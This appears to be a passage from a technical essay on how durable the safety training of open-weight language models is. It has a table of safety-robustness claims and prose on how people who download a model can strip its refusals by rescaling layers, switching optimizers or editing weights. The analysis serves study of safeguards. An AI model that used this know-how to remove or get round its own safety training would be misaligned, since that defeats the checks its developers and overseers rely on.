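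|---|---|---|
| The released model refuses 99% of test requests | No | No |
| The model's safety basin has a certain radius | Yes | No |
| A few Fisher directions control safe answers | Yes | No |
| The harmful loss has a small gradient at release | Yes | No |
| An attack needs 66 steps | Yes | Yes |

The lower rows still matter to a provider, because it controls both the weights and the optimizer. Someone who downloads the model can rescale layers, switch optimizers or edit the weights without gradients, and the model's initial behavior does little to limit how quickly these methods work.

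Rewriting a function can change how fast it learns, but it can't add facts the function doesn't contain. If a model never learned a piece of hazardous biology, an attacker has to supply it through training data or some other source, however flat or sharp the loss surface is.
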